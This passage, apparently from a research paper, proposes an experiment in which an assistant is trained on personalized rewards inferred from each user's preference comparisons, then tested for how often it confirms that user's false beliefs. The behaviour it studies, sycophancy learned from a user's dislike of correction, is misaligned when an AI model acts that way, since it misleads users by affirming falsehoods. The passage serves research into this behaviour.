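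No published study appears to have trained an assistant on a personalized reward and measured its sycophancy. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how much system prompts, memory profiles and alignment methods each contribute. A direct test would be to infer each user's $z$ from comparisons about style alone, train an assistant on the resulting rewards, and count how often it confirms that user's false beliefs. Repeating this with comparisons that include corrections would show how much of the sycophancy comes from learning that a user dislikes being corrected.
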